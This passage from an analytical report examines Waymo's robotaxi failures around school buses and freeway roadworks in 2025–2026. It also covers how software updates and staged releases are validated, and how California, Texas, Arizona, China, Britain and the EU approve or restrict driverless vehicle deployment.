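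In early December the Austin school district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses from different makers, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. The district's head of transportation told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). Such a short trial could easily have missed the problem. If each car ran a test every five minutes, they would have completed 96 tests in total. A fault that appears once in 500 encounters would have had less than a one-in-five chance of showing up in those tests, even if a parking lot were as complicated as a street.

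### The wrong answer on January 12, 2026

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them. Its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one violation in Austin.

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, a school bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street, which has two through lanes each way, no divider and a 35 mph limit. The bus's red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The weather was clear. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

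The Waymo sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus before the assistant answered. The assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the extended stop arms. The car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

The car had stopped correctly, so the fault described in the recall was probably not the cause. Waymo's procedure allowed a remote assistant to overrule the car's correct decision. Testing the new software alone would not have found this problem, because the failure was in the question, the video or the assistant's attention. If an update changes when the car requests help or how the question is worded, the operator has to retest the assistants as well as the car. It might be safer for the car to stay stopped without requesting help when its sensors detect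 flashing red lights, although it would then sometimes wait a long time behind a bus with faulty signals.

### Where the investigations stand

The NTSB's investigation was still open in November 2026. It also covers the other Austin incidents, including one on March 25 that the board added to the case (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*). The board intends to issue safety recommendations. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

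NHTSA had begun its own evaluation in October 2025, when its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) estimated that 2,000 vehicles had the system. On November 6, 2026, the agency replaced that evaluation with a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. A recall query examines whether a remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour near school buses and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

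Most of the violations came after the fix, but the fix may still have made a difference, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks and the period since then is much longer. Judging the fix requires dividing the number of violations by the number of stopped school buses the cars met. NHTSA asked Waymo for both numbers in December 2025, but the total number of incidents is confidential.

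Waymo has said that its cars handle school buses better than human drivers do. Koopman disputes this, comparing 24 violations among about 200 Waymos in Austin with a rate of roughly 1% among local drivers. His comparison is per car, and a taxi that drives all day meets more buses than a private car, so the gap per encounter must be smaller. Comparing the cars with human drivers does not settle whether Waymo should have released the update, because a release can be better than human drivers and still worse than the version it replaced.

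### Checking a new version before release

Engineers usually start with a change-impact analysis. They list every part of the system that uses the changed part's output, then every safety case claim that depends on those parts. The table shows how this might look for a new prediction method.

| What uses the predictions | Evidence now in doubt | Work to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing the way for buses and emergency vehicles | Tests of when the car should move | The same tests, plus cases where it must stay still |
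| Turning across traffic | Simulated turns at junctions | The simulations, with both versions |
| Asking for remote assistance | Estimates of how many staff are needed | A count of requests per hour |
| Emergency braking that uses only raw sensor data | None, if it really is independent | A check of that independence |

Engineers can use the analysis to decide where to look, but not to predict what they will find. It becomes less useful as one large model handles more of the driving, because a change to that model can affect every row. Koopman speculates that Waymo's move towards such a design contributed to the school-bus failures.

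Next, engineers can run the old and new versions on the same logged drives and list every moment where their decisions differ. If the old version waits for a school bus and the new one commands the vehicle to move, one such log is enough to start an inquiry.

Simulation can then vary the scene. A test would have caught the August fault only if it continued after the car stopped, with the stop arm still out, long enough for the predictions to change. The car would have passed a test that ended when it stopped. The test would also have needed versions with the school bus ahead, oncoming and on a side street, and with a second priority vehicle, such as a city bus, waiting behind the car. The car passes only if it stays still until the lights are off and the arm is in. Because the test checks what the car does, it can also catch faults whose causes nobody has diagnosed.

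Road tests in July would have added little, since few school buses run in the summer. Operators could list the conditions that depend on the time of year and test them separately before any release in another season.

The operator also has to decide how much worse the new version can be allowed to perform on any one task. Forbidding every new error would block almost every retrained network. A workable compromise is to allow no decline on a short list of safety-critical tasks, such as stopping for school buses and red lights, and to judge declines on other tasks by the harm they are likely to cause.

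### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, the new version goes to a few cars first and to the rest only if those do well. The size of the first stage determines which faults it can reveal. Waymo's chief safety officer told a local television station that its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. Suppose the number is 3,000 and the new version illegally passes one bus in 500. The operator needs about 1,500 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. That takes ten weeks with the new version on 5% of the fleet and half a week with it on every car, but the full fleet would illegally pass about six buses a week until someone stopped it.

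A stage should therefore last until the cars have met each important condition often enough, because a fixed number of days cannot guarantee this. Operators can shorten the wait by running the new version in the background on every car while the old version drives. The computer records what the new version would have done, and the fleet collects its 1,500 encounters in half a week without passing any buses. This works well for detecting when the new version would move instead of waiting, but poorly for anything that depends on how people respond to the new behaviour.

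If testing misses a fault, the operator can roll the cars back to the earlier version, which may be much quicker than writing a fix. Eighteen days passed between Waymo's decision to send out a fix and the day the last car received it, and its recall report describes no rollback. Rollback may have been unsuitable, for example because the older version lacked other safety improvements or was incompatible with the current map release. An operator that wants rollback as a safeguard has to keep the previous version usable and practise the switch.

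### Counting miles from earlier versions

Koopman argues that the school-bus failures undermine the claim that Waymo's mileage demonstrates its safety. Most of its first 100 million or so miles were driven on other versions of the software. If the fault was new in the autumn of 2025, those miles did not predict it, and if it was old, Waymo had failed to notice or fix it. The strictest response is to restart the mileage count from zero after each update.

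Another approach is to carry the old miles over at a discount. Suppose an operator has driven 100 million miles without a certain type of serious crash, then updates its software and drives 8 million more without one. By the rule of three, its upper limit depends on how much the old miles count:

| Treatment of old miles | Miles counted | Upper limit per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 8 million | 0.38 |
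| Count each as one-fifth of a mile | 28 million | 0.11 |
| Count them in full | 108 million | 0.03 |

If an operator discards its earlier miles after each update, its record accurately reflects what it has measured on the current version, but some claims become impossible. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week and updates every six weeks never has more than 24 million miles on one version. The comparison with human death rates needs 273 million miles without a death, which would take this fleet about 68 weeks without an update. The rule could also give operators a reason to delay fixes, because each fix would erase their whole record.

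Discounting older miles avoids this, but it helps much only if those miles keep most of their weight. If the same fleet halves the weight of its older miles at each update, its total is 24 million plus 12 million plus 6 million and so on, which never exceeds 48 million. To reach 273 million, it would have to keep at least 91% of the weight at each update.

The discount is also a guess, so the resulting limit no longer has a 95% guarantee. Engineers might base the discount on how often the two versions agree in replayed drives, but school buses are so rare that a new version could fail at every one and still agree with the old version more than 99% of the time. Engineers could set a separate discount for each condition and ignore old encounters with buses after a change to the predictions. But they would first have to suspect that the change affected buses, and apparently nobody suspected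 this in August 2025.

Miles driven on earlier software versions may be better evidence about how safely the company updates its software than about the current version. Suppose an operator has made 30 releases and none introduced a serious new fault. If each release counts as one trial, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 10% for the chance that the next release will introduce one. This is a modest claim, and it would need revising after a failure like the one in August 2025. In the bootstrapping method, this estimate could form part of the prior confidence in each new version.

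### Rules for updates

UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, requires manufacturers to have an audited system for managing updates. It applies in countries that have adopted it, including Japan and the members of the European Union. Before each update, the manufacturer must assess and record whether the update affects any approved system, whether other systems depend on the changed one, and whether the update alters anything needed for safe driving. If the update affects an approval, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority. If an over-the-air installation fails, the vehicle must return to its previous version or a safe state, but this does not help when the update installs successfully and the new software drives badly.

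ISO 24089, a voluntary standard from 2023, covers the engineering behind such a system, including preparing an update package, checking that it suits each vehicle, and running the release campaign. Neither ISO 24089 nor Regulation 156 prescribes a set of driving scenarios. An analysis under Regulation 156 would have caught the school-bus fault only if someone had thought to connect the new predictions with the older feature.

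The United States has not adopted Regulation 156, and federal law does not require NHTSA to approve ADS updates in advance. NHTSA acts mainly when it suspects a safety defect. A manufacturer that recalls its software must describe the remedy, if necessary in an amended report, as NHTSA required in the flood recall. Waymo was also still writing the remedy software for its freeway recall when NHTSA acknowledged that recall.

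NHTSA can demand much more once it investigates. In December 2025, it asked Waymo for every relevant design change since March 2020, with the reason, the versions before and after, and whether Waymo had withdrawn the old version. It also asked about changes planned for the next 120 days and the measures used to judge safety. A company that does not answer fully and promptly risks penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day. If a regulator received the same answers before a release, it could question the tests while there was still time to add another test.

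China intervenes earlier than this, and since 2021 its industry ministry has barred manufacturers from adding or updating automated driving functions over the air without approval. A mandatory national standard, GB 44496-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026 and has much in common with Regulation 156. Robotaxis on trial permits must also follow the rules of the city where they drive. Prior approval lets officials ask how updated cars will handle school buses before the cars encounter any on the road. But it can also delay an urgent fix, so a regulator would need a faster route for repairs and for returning to a version it had already approved.

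## Permits and the stages of official approval

An operator can keep most of the evidence described so far private unless a regulator demands it. California's regulators demand more than those in most states. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides where and in what conditions the cars may drive, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry passengers.

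### The three driving permits

The California DMV adopted new rules on April 28, 2026. According to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply for deployment, which means operation outside a test programme. DMV staff decide at each stage and may consult outside experts about the safety case.

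The table gives the requirements for ordinary cars from the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. Heavy trucks need ten times the mileage. The Teamsters union has sued the DMV over the truck rules, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*.

| Permit | What the company files about the ODD | Testing required first | To enlarge the area |
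|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A safety case, which need not describe the ODD | Controlled tests that imitate each intended ODD | Controlled tests for any new ODD |
| Driverless testing | The ODD, and the common conditions in which the car is unreliable | 50,000 miles with a driver, throughout the ODD | 25,000 miles with a driver, and an updated safety case |
| Deployment | The same, plus a certificate that the car cannot drive itself outside the ODD | 50,000 miles throughout the ODD, on a driverless permit if the service will be driverless | 25,000 miles, and an updated safety case |

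The company can justify the certificate for deployment much more easily for a boundary on a map than for weather, which the car has to recognise. The company therefore also has to explain how the car recognises bad weather and what it does when it is outside the ODD.

A company applying for its first driverless deployment permit also submits a year of crash reports and records of hard braking and "immobilizations". An immobilization occurs when a car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it. A taxi that waits an hour for a remote assistant and then drives off by itself does not count, so these records could leave out much of what went wrong in the San Francisco blackout.

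Once a company has a deployment permit, it needs the DMV's approval to add a new area, road type, vehicle model or level of automation. It also needs approval to change its operating hours or drop a restriction on conditions. Raising the top speed requires approval only if the increase is more than 15 mph. By that wording, a company could raise its top speed from 35 to 50 mph without an amended application, although the braking distance would double. The list of changes that need approval does not mention fleet size or new driving software.

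The DMV must approve a complete application if it is satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk". For driverless cars, it must also wait 30 days after notifying the public. Testing permits last two years, but deployment permits have no expiry date. The DMV can restrict a deployment permit later, as it did in November 2026 when it barred Waymo from California's freeways (Paoletto 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

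Since July 1, 2026, police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The notice records the alleged violation, the time and the place, and the company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 hours if the officer marks it as urgent. The DMV can then demand video, sensor data and the software version. The rule on notices sets no fine, so their main value is as evidence. But an officer has to be there to see the violation, so a city with more traffic police will produce more notices.

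### Permission to carry passengers

The CPUC runs two pilot programmes, in which rides must be free, and two deployment programmes, in which companies may charge. Each pair has one programme with a safety driver and one without. Waymo gained entry to all four between July 2019 and August 2023. The law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that the DMV's new rules leave these requirements unchanged.

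A company needs a DMV deployment permit, insurance and a passenger safety plan to charge for driverless rides. The plan has to cover several things, including how riders find the right car, how they reach a human during the trip, and what the company does if someone outside the car is hostile. The CPUC relies on the DMV's approval and does not assess the ODD itself.

According to CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144*, a company's first application for paid driverless service goes through public review and a vote by the commissioners. If a later expansion would "materially affect" the passenger safety plan, the company files a revised plan, and CPUC staff decide whether it meets the existing requirements. The table shows Waymo's progress through both agencies.

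| Area | DMV approval | Filed with the CPUC | CPUC approval | Days at the CPUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | Before the CPUC filing | December 12, 2022 | August 10, 2023 | 241 |
| Parts of Los Angeles, more of the San Francisco Peninsula | January 11, 2024 | January 19, 2024 | March 1, 2024 | 42 |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | March 17, 2025 | March 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | 54 |
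| Sacramento, San Diego, much more of the Bay Area and greater Los Angeles | November 21, 2025 | January 28, 2026 | August 14, 2026 | 198 |

### The approval of August 2026

The last of these steps was by far the largest. Until then, Waymo could operate in Northern California only on the San Francisco Peninsula and in San José, and in Southern California mainly within the Los Angeles city limits (CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*). The new area stretched from Santa Rosa and Napa to Chula Vista, near the Mexican border. The approval also covered the Ojai van.

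The DMV made its decision five months before it adopted the new rules, so the current requirement of 25,000 miles for an enlargement did not yet apply. The evidence Waymo gave the DMV is not in the public file. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), its application to the CPUC, includes the approved ODD, in which only the map had changed. In the letter, Waymo describes its technology as "highly transferable to new environments" and promises a "thorough validation process" before it drives without a human in any new area.

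The dates suggest that most of this validation came after the DMV's approval. Waymo had begun preparing its San Diego service only 18 days before the approval and began driving manually in Sacramento about three months after it, so the DMV can have had little evidence from either city. KALW's *Waymo expanding to Sacramento, San Diego* (2026) reports that Waymo's test cars in Sacramento still had technicians on board in August, when the CPUC also approved driverless service there.

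Waymo's filing with the CPUC was mainly about passengers. The revised safety plan described how riders could honk the horn to find their car, change their drop-off point during the trip, and signal an urgent need for help. It also described a way for staff to send a replacement car after an interrupted ride, and a team that prepares for major incidents. A footnote cited Waymo's published crash comparisons.

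The CPUC received 29 supportive responses, including ones from Mothers Against Drunk Driving, the California Bicycle Coalition and groups representing blind people. The supporters expected fewer crashes and easier travel for people who cannot drive.

The two protests both came from San Diego. The board of the city's Metropolitan Transit System had voted 12–1 in January to oppose driverless services without local oversight, according to the Times of San Diego (2026). In its protest, the agency cited the San Francisco blackout and warned that stopped Waymos could block its buses and trolleys. It also argued that Waymo would harm the taxi trade, which the agency regulates, and that cities should have a say in whether the service comes. Its taxicab committee asked the CPUC to reject the application because of the threat to jobs and small businesses.

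Waymo (2026) replied that neither protest disputed that its application was complete or that its passenger safety plan was adequate. CPUC rules do not allow protests on policy grounds when a company is following an existing order. Waymo added that no other local agency in the new area had objected.

CPUC staff took longer over this application than over the previous two. They suspended it for further review, according to CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*. On May 1 they asked Waymo how it stops children from riding alone and how it protects riders during major disruptions. Waymo answered two weeks later with a supplement describing its age checks, its detection of unaccompanied minors, its incident teams and how it communicates with riders. Nobody protested the supplement.

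In its approval letter, the California Public Utilities Commission accepted Waymo's argument about the protests. Staff wrote that safe operation on public roads was a matter for the DMV, and that local control and competition with taxis belonged in a separate rulemaking. They found the passenger safety plan complete and approved it.

The ruling follows the CPUC's own rules, but it left the transit agency's most concrete concern, that a stopped taxi could block a trolley line, without proper consideration. This is a question about driving, so the CPUC referred it to the DMV, which had approved San Diego two months before the transit board voted. The CPUC staff's question about disruptions partly covered the problem, but it concerned the safety of riders, not people stuck on a trolley behind an empty taxi.

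### Whether the stages test evidence

Under the DMV's new rules, a company must submit data on crashes and hard braking with its first deployment application, and it must describe a safety case that covers malfunctions, inadequate functions, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and operations. It signs these documents under penalty of perjury.

The mileage requirement is much weaker evidence. By the rule of three, 25,000 miles without a crash supports an upper limit of 120 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the United States have about 4 per million miles, including unreported crashes. The requirement could rule out only cars that crash at least about 30 times as often as people do. Fifty cars driving 100 miles a day could cover the required distance in five days.

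Those miles can still expose common local problems, such as a confusing junction or a rule missing from the map, but how many they expose depends on where and when the cars drive. The rules require testing "throughout" the intended ODD but set no minimum for any one city, road type or kind of weather. For an expansion the size of Waymo's, a company could drive 20,000 miles in San Diego and divide the rest among three other regions, all in dry weather.

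The larger weakness is that nobody outside the DMV knows what would lead it to reject an application. The rules set no maximum crash rate and no required result for any test, and approval depends on whether the department is "satisfied". A fixed threshold would be hard to write for every ODD, and companies might do no more than meet it. But the DMV could publish its reasons for each decision, including the main measurements it relied on and how much of the driving took place in the new area.

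The CPUC mostly checks documents at its stage, as its rules provide. Its review was still useful in 2026, because Waymo's first filing did not explain in enough detail how the company handles disruptions, and staff obtained a fuller account. The two approvals came 266 days apart, but the gap probably did little to delay Waymo, which needed most of that time to prepare its San Diego and Sacramento services.

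### Texas, Arizona and the federal regulator

Texas had few rules specific to driverless cars until its legislature passed Senate Bill 2807 in 2025. Since late May 2026, a company has needed authorization from the Texas DMV to operate driverless vehicles commercially. The company certifies that its vehicles can obey traffic laws, stop safely if the automated system fails, record data, and meet federal equipment standards. It also files a plan for emergency services. The DMV can suspend or restrict the authorization if it finds that the vehicles endanger the public.

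The Texas law sets no minimum mileage and does not require a safety case. One authorization covers the whole state, so a company already operating in Dallas needs no further permission to start operating in Fort Worth. Waymo's cars drove into floodwater in San Antonio in April, before the authorization requirement took effect, but the new application would not have required evidence about floods.

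Arizona relies on similar statements under a 2021 law. A company certifies to the state that its vehicles can follow traffic law and stop safely, and provides a plan for dealing with the police. It also needs a ride-hailing permit to offer paid rides.

The federal government adds no approval stage before deployment. Manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal equipment standards, and they need NHTSA's permission in advance only if a vehicle departs from those standards, for example because it lacks a required control. Once the vehicles are on the road, companies must report crashes, the most serious within five days, and NHTSA can investigate defects and seek recalls.

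This gives NHTSA little influence over a problem that causes no crash and might not count as a defect. In July 2026 its parent agency, the Department of Transportation, urged developers to keep their vehicles from obstructing police, fire engines and ambulances. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports that the department called a vehicle that cannot deal safely with first responders "a danger to the general public". A state that issues permits could require developers to fix this before it approves their next expansion.

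Waymo's injury crash rates are slightly lower in Phoenix and Austin, where the rules are lighter, than in San Francisco and Los Angeles. This is weak evidence about the effect of the rules, because Waymo develops one system for all its cities, and that system has to meet California's requirements. A fairer comparison would use both the crashes and the mileage of companies that operate only in Texas or Arizona.

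### China, Britain and Europe

Other countries have divided the decision differently.

| Scheme | How approval works | Role of local government | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Companies obtain permits for tests, passenger trials and paid service in stages | City authorities issue the permits | National trial rules date from 2021, and several cities have added their own laws |
| Britain: Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The government authorises vehicles and licenses operators, with separate permits for passenger services | Taxi licensing authorities must consent to taxi-like services | The government planned passenger permits from spring 2026 and the full system for the second half of 2027 |
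| European Union: Regulation 2022/1426 | A national authority audits the manufacturer and tests the vehicle, and other members recognise the approval | Each member state decides where the vehicles may operate | In force since 2022, initially with a limit of 1,500 vehicles of each type a year |
| UN regulation on automated driving | The approval authority assesses the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and test results | Left to each country | Adopted in June 2026, with entry into force expected in early 2027 |

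China's 2021 rules require a company to test for at least 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres on the roads or in the area where it plans to carry passengers. This is very little driving by the standards of crash statistics, but all of it has to be local. When California approved expansion to Sacramento, its regulator had much more evidence in total but almost none from that city. A weakness of the Chinese system is that officials who have competed to attract robotaxi companies also decide whether to let them expand.

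European type approval treats the vehicle separately from the place where it will operate. In Germany, for example, a federal authority approves the vehicle, and the responsible state authority then approves the operating area. An engineer can assess the brakes and sensors once for the whole continent, while someone who knows the local roads judges whether the ODD suits those roads. This division works less well for learned software, because whether it detects an unlit cyclist or interprets a local sign correctly may depend on both the vehicle and the place.

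The UN regulation is closest to California's new approach, because it relies on a safety case and requires monitoring after approval. It will apply only in countries that adopt it under the UN's 1958 agreement on vehicle approvals. The United States and China are not parties to that agreement, so the regulation will not directly govern the two largest robotaxi markets. Both countries have joined a parallel 1998 agreement, under which countries write global technical rules into their own law.

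Britain's full scheme will set a driving standard as well as a procedure. The government's safety principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is stricter than matching the average driver, but someone will still have to turn "careful and competent" into scenarios and measurements.

### Who should decide, the state or the city

San Francisco asked the CPUC years ago to limit robotaxis to trials run in collaboration with local authorities. The CPUC refused, saying this would create a "patchwork of local regulations" and give cities "veto power" over the service. When San Francisco's transport agencies protested Waymo's first paid driverless permit, they complained of a lack of gradual steps, open data and monitoring. The CPUC found that these complaints were not proper grounds for a protest. In 2023, the city's agencies also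 sought a rehearing and a stay of the approval.

The industry has a strong practical argument against letting each city refuse. Waymo's reply to the protests lists 19 municipalities in its new area, and only as examples. If each could refuse, a taxi might have to drop its passenger at a city limit or detour around a town that had refused. Each city would also have to judge sensors, software and crash statistics, and most have nobody qualified to do it. A city that regulates taxis might refuse in order to protect them rather than for safety reasons. In cities that refused, people who cannot drive would have to wait for a service already available in neighbouring cities.

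Cities answer that they bear the consequences, because they run the buses and fire engines that get stuck behind a stopped taxi. In 2023, the California Transit Association pointed to repeated cases of driverless cars blocking light rail tracks and bus lanes in San Francisco, according to Santa Monica Next's *City Offers a Sneak Peek at Its Waymo Strategy* (2023). San Francisco wanted measures short of a ban. It asked the company to share data with its host cities, keep out of the dense downtown at rush hour, and introduce its service more slowly.

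Some cities want the power to refuse. San Diego's transit board called for communities to have the right to vote on whether driverless vehicles may operate. *MTS Board Passes Resolution to Push Back on Driverless Vehicle Expansion* (2026), published by the City of San Diego in January, described the position as "pro-worker, pro-safety, and pro-democracy" and not against technology. The case for a vote is stronger on jobs and street use, where residents disagree about what they want, than on whether the software can recognise a cyclist. Giving cities a say would not always lead to refusal, since Sacramento's leaders have said robotaxis could reduce pedestrian deaths there.

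Under the current rules, a company applying for its first deployment permit must notify local authorities of the ODD, every public road it plans to use, the start date and the hours. The city has no formal right to reply, but local emergency officials can send a company a message marking out an area. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area. This would help with a fire or a police standoff if an official has time to send the message.

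Giving cities a right to submit evidence would be a reasonable compromise. A city could list its local hazards, such as streets that flood, trolley crossings and fire station exits, and the operator would have to explain in its safety case how the cars handle each one. The DMV would still make the decision, so no city could block the service by objecting, but it would hear from people with local knowledge first. San Diego's transit agency could then have raised the problem of blocked trolley tracks before the DMV approved the map.

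## Cutting back the domain after incidents, and restoring it

A regulator that has approved an expansion can reverse it, and operators often withdraw before anyone orders them to. Cutting back the domain is usually the fastest remedy for a dangerous fault because an operator that knows where or when the fault appears can keep its cars away before it understands the cause. In May 2026, Waymo restricted freeway driving one day after seven of its cars drove into roadworks in the Bay Area. Waymo took four weeks to start installing new software and almost six to finish.

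### Forms of contraction

| Form | Example | Effect | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Waymo during the San Francisco storm, November 2026 | Stops new trips at once | Cars already on the road still have to get off it |
| Excluded road type | Waymo on freeways, May and November 2026 | Removes the condition from the domain | Ends many safe trips as well |
| Weather limit | Waymo after the San Antonio floods | Keeps cars away when the hazard is likely | Depends on the forecast |
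| Smaller fleet | Cruise, August 2023 | Reduces the number of failures | Each remaining car is as risky as before |
| Suspended permit | Cruise, October 2023 | Lets the regulator decide when the cars return | Stops safe driving along with unsafe driving |

Operators can also lower speeds, shorten hours or put safety drivers back in the cars.

Cutting back the domain works best when the operator can locate the condition in advance. Freeways are on the map, so a car can plan a route without them. A school bus can stop on almost any street, so Waymo could have avoided school buses only by closing much of its service during the hours they run. The freeway cutback was still much broader than the problem, because Waymo stopped using every freeway to avoid a small number of closed lanes.

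### Waymo's freeway withdrawals in 2026

The first incidents were in Phoenix, where one Waymo on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks. In the Bay Area on May 18, seven cars drove between cones closing off the next lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), first filed on June 17, Waymo attributes the Bay Area events to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. For example, software trying to avoid being hit from behind might steer through a gap in the cones instead of braking hard.

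These were capability gaps, since freeways were in the domain and roadworks are common on them.

After the April events, Waymo suspended freeway driving in Phoenix while its engineers worked on the problem, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* Its Bay Area cars, which had the same automated driving system, kept using freeways, and a month later seven of them entered a closure there. Limiting the suspension to Phoenix made some sense if the problem was missing information about planned closures in Phoenix. But until an operator knows that a fault has a local cause, it is safer to assume that every car with the same software has it.

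On May 19, Waymo suspended freeway service more widely. *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* (FOX Business) reports that the company confirmed the pause two days later and kept its cars running on surface streets. According to SFist (2026), Waymo cited "recent technical learnings" but no particular incident. News reports linked the pause to a video by a passenger, who wrote that the car had sped up among construction trucks and that police had chased it.

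| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six cars enter closed freeways in Phoenix, and Waymo limits freeway driving there |
| May 18 | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the Bay Area |
| May 19 | Waymo suspends freeway service |
| June 8 | Its Safety Board decides to recall 3,871 vehicles (26E035) |
| June 16 | The new software starts to reach the cars |
| June 25 | Waymo starts to resume freeway driving |
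| June 29 | The last driverless car receives the software |
| October 1 – November 6 | Eight more closed-lane events |
| November 6 | Waymo issues an update to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| November 9 | Three more closed-lane events |
| November 11 | California bars Waymo from its freeways |
| November 17 | The order becomes public, and Waymo confirms that it has left freeways in its other markets too |
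| November 19 | Waymo files a recall of 4,488 vehicles (26E086) |

The closed-lane events that led to the November recall involved no collisions or injuries. Waymo had offered freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). On November 30, Rivers reported that the company was still working on a remedy and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

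### When the Highway 101 event happened

California cited an incident in which three Waymos entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, but reports disagree about its date. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* gives November 5, and says a Waymo tried to overtake a rolling roadblock, or traffic break, on November 6. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on November 17, places both incidents in the previous week, which began on November 9.

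November 9 is the much more likely date for the Highway 101 events, because the recall documents list three closed-lane events that day, which matches the number of cars. The traffic break would then have been on November 10. According to *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026), a television station shared the video that day. California issued its order the next day.

Wilkins quotes the recall notice as saying the November 6 update was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". The update failed to keep the cars out of the closure if they entered it on November 9, but not if they entered on November 5, before the update.

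### What supported the return in June

In the amended report it sent to NHTSA on July 2, Waymo said its new software was better at recognising freeway construction zones, gave them more weight against other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo said it had also improved how it identified planned closures and given remote assistants more ways to help a car that entered one.

The report contains no test results, such as how many closures cars with the new software had passed or how often they had entered one. It reached NHTSA a week after the cars had started to return, and the June 17 version had described the remedy only in general terms. Waymo may have had good results and shared them with regulators privately, but the public record shows only that it had changed the software.

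A reasonable test could easily have missed the remaining fault. Suppose the whole fleet passes 1,000 freeway closures a day. Eleven events in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9 would then be about one per 3,600 closures. Nine nights passed between the first installation and the return. If 50 cars with specialists on board had each passed ten closures a night in that time, they would have passed 4,500 closures, with about a 29% chance of no failure. A 95% chance of at least one failure would require about 22 nights.

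Even that estimate is optimistic, because cars passing the same closure tend to succeed or fail together. Seven cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on one day, and three did so on November 9. If ten cars pass one row of cones safely, the operator learns little about how they would handle a different layout.

The recurrence shows that the remedy was not good enough for the service Waymo was running by October, though it may have worked earlier. All eleven closed-lane events fell in the last 40 of the 138 days after June 25, which would almost never happen if such events were equally likely every day. Either Waymo did not count earlier events in the November recall, or something changed in the autumn. The fleet may have driven more freeway miles, road crews may have closed more lanes, or a later release may have weakened the fix. The June recall also covered only fifth-generation cars,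 while the November one included the sixth generation, so some of the autumn failures may have involved cars for which nobody had tested the June remedy.

Waymo reacted more slowly in the autumn than in the spring. In May it stopped driving on freeways the day after seven cars entered closed lanes. In October and early November it had eight events over five weeks and responded with an update, and it stopped driving on freeways nationwide only after California had acted. Although eight events over five weeks are less alarming than seven cars in one day, the later events came after a fix that should have prevented them, which is a reason to react faster.

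### California's order

The order took effect on November 11 and applies to both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo can still test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. The DMV called driverless freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering construction zones where people were working, despite earlier restrictions and corrections.

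The traffic break also contributed. Potter explains in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that highway patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 to clear debris. Waymo's June remedy had improved the response to emergency vehicles only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. It was not designed for a police line on an otherwise open freeway.

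To have the order lifted, Waymo must show the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action. Potter reports that Waymo must prove its driverless system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. The DMV has not set a timetable.

This condition is better than a promise to fix construction zones because it includes the police line and can cover related hazards. But "reliably" has no published threshold. One official might accept a few dozen clean runs, while another might want thousands. The DMV may have given Waymo more precise terms in private. If so, publishing them would let outsiders judge the eventual return.

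### Cruise in 2023

Cruise began cutting back one week after California let it charge for rides across San Francisco at all hours. On August 17, 2023, one of its cars collided with a fire engine that was heading to an emergency, injuring the car's passenger. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the department investigated, and Cruise agreed to run at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

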